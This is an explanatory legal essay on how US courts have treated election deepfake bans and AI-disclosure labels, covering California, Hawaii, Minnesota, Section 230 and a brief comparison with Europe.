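Exacting scrutiny comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court upheld rules requiring campaigns to report their donors. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court applied it to disclaimers that name an ad's sponsor. The justices split five to four over whether companies and unions could spend unlimited sums on elections, but eight upheld the disclaimer rules.

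Citizens United wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton. Each ad had to spend about four seconds naming the group responsible, and two of the ads were only ten seconds long. The group objected that the notice took up its time and made its ads less effective. The Supreme Court rejected the objection because disclaimers do not stop anyone from speaking and help voters know who is speaking. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on this point because he thought disclosure exposed donors to retaliation.

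A sponsor line is easier to defend than most compelled speech because the sponsor already knows it paid for the ad and the notice passes no judgment on the ad. The Supreme Court has been less willing to uphold such duties for individuals. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court ruled for her, partly because readers learn little from an unknown author's name. It considered reporting campaign spending to election officials less intrusive than putting a name on the leaflet.

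Courts have also resisted requiring publishers to make disclosures. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who had bought each political ad and for how much. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court held that the law failed even exacting scrutiny. The law burdened sites that merely carried the ads and gave them a reason to refuse political advertising, as Google had already done in Maryland. It was also poorly suited to preventing such interference, because Russian operatives had relied mostly on unpaid social media posts rather than ads on news sites. The ruling covered only the newspaper publishers that sued.

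Broadcasters hold licences to use public airwaves and have less protection, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's rule on foreign-government sponsors.

### California: a ban with a label for satire

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", released a fake campaign ad in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 into law. Kohls sued the same day.

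AB 2839 was mainly a ban. In the 120 days before an election, it prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, a realistic fake of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Labeling exempted only satire and fakes that candidates made of themselves. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest other text.

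In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked almost all of California's law. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections and made its legality depend on whether it was true. The Supreme Court has held that lies do not lose First Amendment protection simply because they are lies. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought it could rely on rebuttals and existing laws, such as defamation law.

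He also found that the label would cover the whole frame of Kohls' video. This can easily happen by accident because of the rule about the largest text. In an invented example, a video's title has letters a fifth as tall as the picture, with room for two words on a line. California's 11-word satire notice would need six lines at that size, and only five would fit. The FCC instead requires the letters in sponsor lines to be at least 4% of the picture's height, whatever other text appears.

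Mendez thought the label would fail even the more lenient tests. But he described labelling as less restrictive than a ban and wrote that such requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". He left one in force, which requires candidates who use fake audio of themselves to include a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its *Kohls v. Bonta* case page that California did not appeal.

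Mendez was harder on labels in his final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). California asked him to treat the satire notice as campaign disclosure and apply exacting scrutiny. He refused, writing that strict scrutiny applies even to a pure transparency rule if it compels speech outside commerce. He compared the notice with a San Francisco health warning that had to fill 20% of each ad for sugary drinks and that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had found too burdensome.

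California proposed dropping the size rule to save the rest of the notice. Mendez thought this would leave a law that required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. He rejected the spoken notice for candidates on similar grounds. He also found the law too vague, since a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose the candidate some votes and win others. His order blocks enforcement only against Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts satire.

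*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, attributes the rulings in California and Hawaii to the lack of an exemption for satire. That is misleading for California, whose law exempted satire that carried a label. The label requirement was one of Judge Mendez's main objections to the law.

### Hawaii: a ban that any speaker could avoid with a label

Hawaii's Act 191 is a closer test of a labelling requirement, because a label made any fake lawful. From February of each election year until the general election, about nine months, the law barred people from recklessly distributing an unlabelled, realistic fake in an election "advertisement" if it risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. It defined "advertisement" broadly enough to include an ordinary social media post.

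The label had to state that the media "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows something that did not occur. On a video, the label had to appear throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original. A first violation was a petty misdemeanor.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". The state argued that the law did not cover satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Judge Shanlyn Park noted that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she applied strict scrutiny and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. She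 ruled on 30 January, three days before the law was due to take effect again.

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but found that the state had not shown that public education, rebuttals and existing laws would be inadequate. Hawaii's own expert agreed that better media literacy would make people less likely to believe deepfakes, but objected mainly that it would cost more. Park also found the law too broad. The state's lawyers conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person, and it applied to anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define.

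Park held that the label was itself content-based regulation because it changed what the speaker said, so a notice in smaller letters would also have faced strict scrutiny. That is a bad sign for Michigan's deepfake rule, whose notice has nearly the same wording, although a Hawaii court's ruling does not bind judges in Michigan.

In the Nancy Pelosi experiment, a fact-check did not repair the politician's reputation, which casts some doubt on Park's confidence in rebuttals. But labels have the same weakness, and under strict scrutiny the state bears the burden of proof. It would need evidence that a label does something a candidate's denial cannot, and the label experiments did not compare the two.

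As of August 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures still listed both states' laws as struck down, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*.

### Minnesota: a ban that no court has judged

Minnesota's criminal ban on unauthorised deepfakes of candidates applies in the 90 days before an election, even if the deepfakes are labelled. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state representative who had reposted his Harris video.

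In January 2025 the trial judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes while the case continued. She also excluded a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation, which cited articles that an AI model had made up. On 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld her refusal to block the law, without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. The court thought Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

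Kohls failed for a different reason. His video's title included the word "parody", so the law did not threaten him personally and he lacked standing. In its petition for a rehearing by the full court, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objects that the title does not appear in the video and that the ban depends only on how realistic the video is. The objection is reasonable because people who see a copy elsewhere may never see the title. California had argued that a voter could take the same video for a real ad.

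The institute filed its petition in March. Minnesota's ban was still in force in August, when Axios listed it among the current prohibitions. That month, the Eighth Circuit exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, for the midterms from a different Minnesota law on election misinformation in general, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The decision did not concern AI or labels, but it shows that the court will block a limit on election speech before trial.

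### Platforms and section 230

Requiring social media companies to label content raises a separate question under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported.

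In August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 under section 230. Legal Newsline reports that his decision did not address the First Amendment and covered only two platforms. A state that requires platforms to apply labels could therefore lose in court even if the label is small, neutral and constitutional.

X, Elon Musk's social media company, made the same section 230 argument against Minnesota's ban. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim in December 2025 but did not address X's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. FindLaw explains that she dismissed it for lack of standing, because X might not be criminally liable for its users' videos. X then amended its complaint, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

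Section 230 does not protect the person who makes a video, so it does not prevent a law from requiring a campaign to label its own ad. But the statute makes it hard for a state to copy China's rule that platforms must label suspected AI content when the user does not. Congress could change that by amending Section 230.

### What each side argues

Defenders of labelling laws say that an AI label, like a sponsor line, gives voters a useful fact and leaves the speaker free to speak. In *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for these laws, said that 20 other states had taken the same basic approach. He thought unusual features of California's law, including the rule about the largest text, might have influenced Mendez. If so, the ruling may not threaten laws that require a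 more modest notice. Defenders can also point out that a fake confession harms the person shown, who never agreed to speak.

Challengers reply that a sponsor line identifies the speaker, whereas a notice such as Hawaii's contradicts the message. The difference matters most for satire, which often works by looking real for a moment. Mendez said a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Challengers also fear that politicians will use vague laws against their critics. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the Hawaii decision as a victory for satirical commentary.

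The satire argument is strong, but it does not apply to a campaign that wants viewers to believe its fake recording is genuine. Such a campaign would have to claim a right to mislead them, which is a much less attractive argument in court, although the protection for false speech gives it some support.

None of these rulings decided whether a state can require a modest label on a realistic fake in a paid ad, with an exemption for satire, which is the question that matters most for the other states. The answer may depend on whether a court treats the label as campaign disclosure, which *Citizens United* supports, or as compelled speech about the content of a message, which would probably face strict scrutiny. Oregon could raise the question if it takes Jonathan Lockwood to court over his unlabelled videos. But he says nobody could mistake them for real, so a judge might rule for him without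 reaching the constitutional question.

### A label that works and a label that survives

An AI label that includes a warning lowers belief in the message more than a plain label does, so a state that wants to correct false beliefs has reason to choose a large notice with a warning. But the stronger the warning, the more it resembles a judgment that speakers are forced to make about their own message.

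Research on labels can therefore help challengers. New York and Oregon require the word "manipulated", which is hard to call neutral because people associate it with misleading content. Challengers can also cite the label penalty as a burden on the speaker, particularly the consultants' finding that a disclaimer hurt even an ad made without AI. The penalty alone should not defeat a label under exacting scrutiny, since the Supreme Court upheld sponsor lines despite the complaint that they made ads less effective.

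In the San Francisco case, the appeals court noted evidence that a warning half the size would have served the city's purpose. A state could better answer the same objection if it tested several label sizes on real campaign ads and chose the smallest that most viewers noticed.

Under current rulings, the easiest label to defend would be a short factual statement on paid ads, with a fixed size and an exemption for satire. The sponsor, not the website carrying the ad, would have to add it. Michigan's advertising rule is fairly close to this, though it has no general exemption for satire. But viewers often miss short notices, and such a rule would not cover unpaid posts like the Harris video, which prompted California to legislate.

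A state could also require campaigns to declare their use of AI in a public file instead of in the ad, as the FCC proposed for broadcasters in 2024. *McIntyre* suggests that such a report would be easier to defend than a notice in the message, although the state would still have to justify it. Park mentioned another possibility, a government database or committee that flags deceptive content. That would compel nobody to speak, but voters may not trust a state government to judge attacks on its own governor.

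### Europe

European courts usually ask whether a limit on speech is proportionate to its purpose. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect other people's rights. A rule about political content is therefore not presumed invalid, as it would be under strict scrutiny in the United States. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which an American court would almost certainly strike down. The EU's AI Act can therefore require disclosure even on satire, though a court could still find a particular notice disproportionate.
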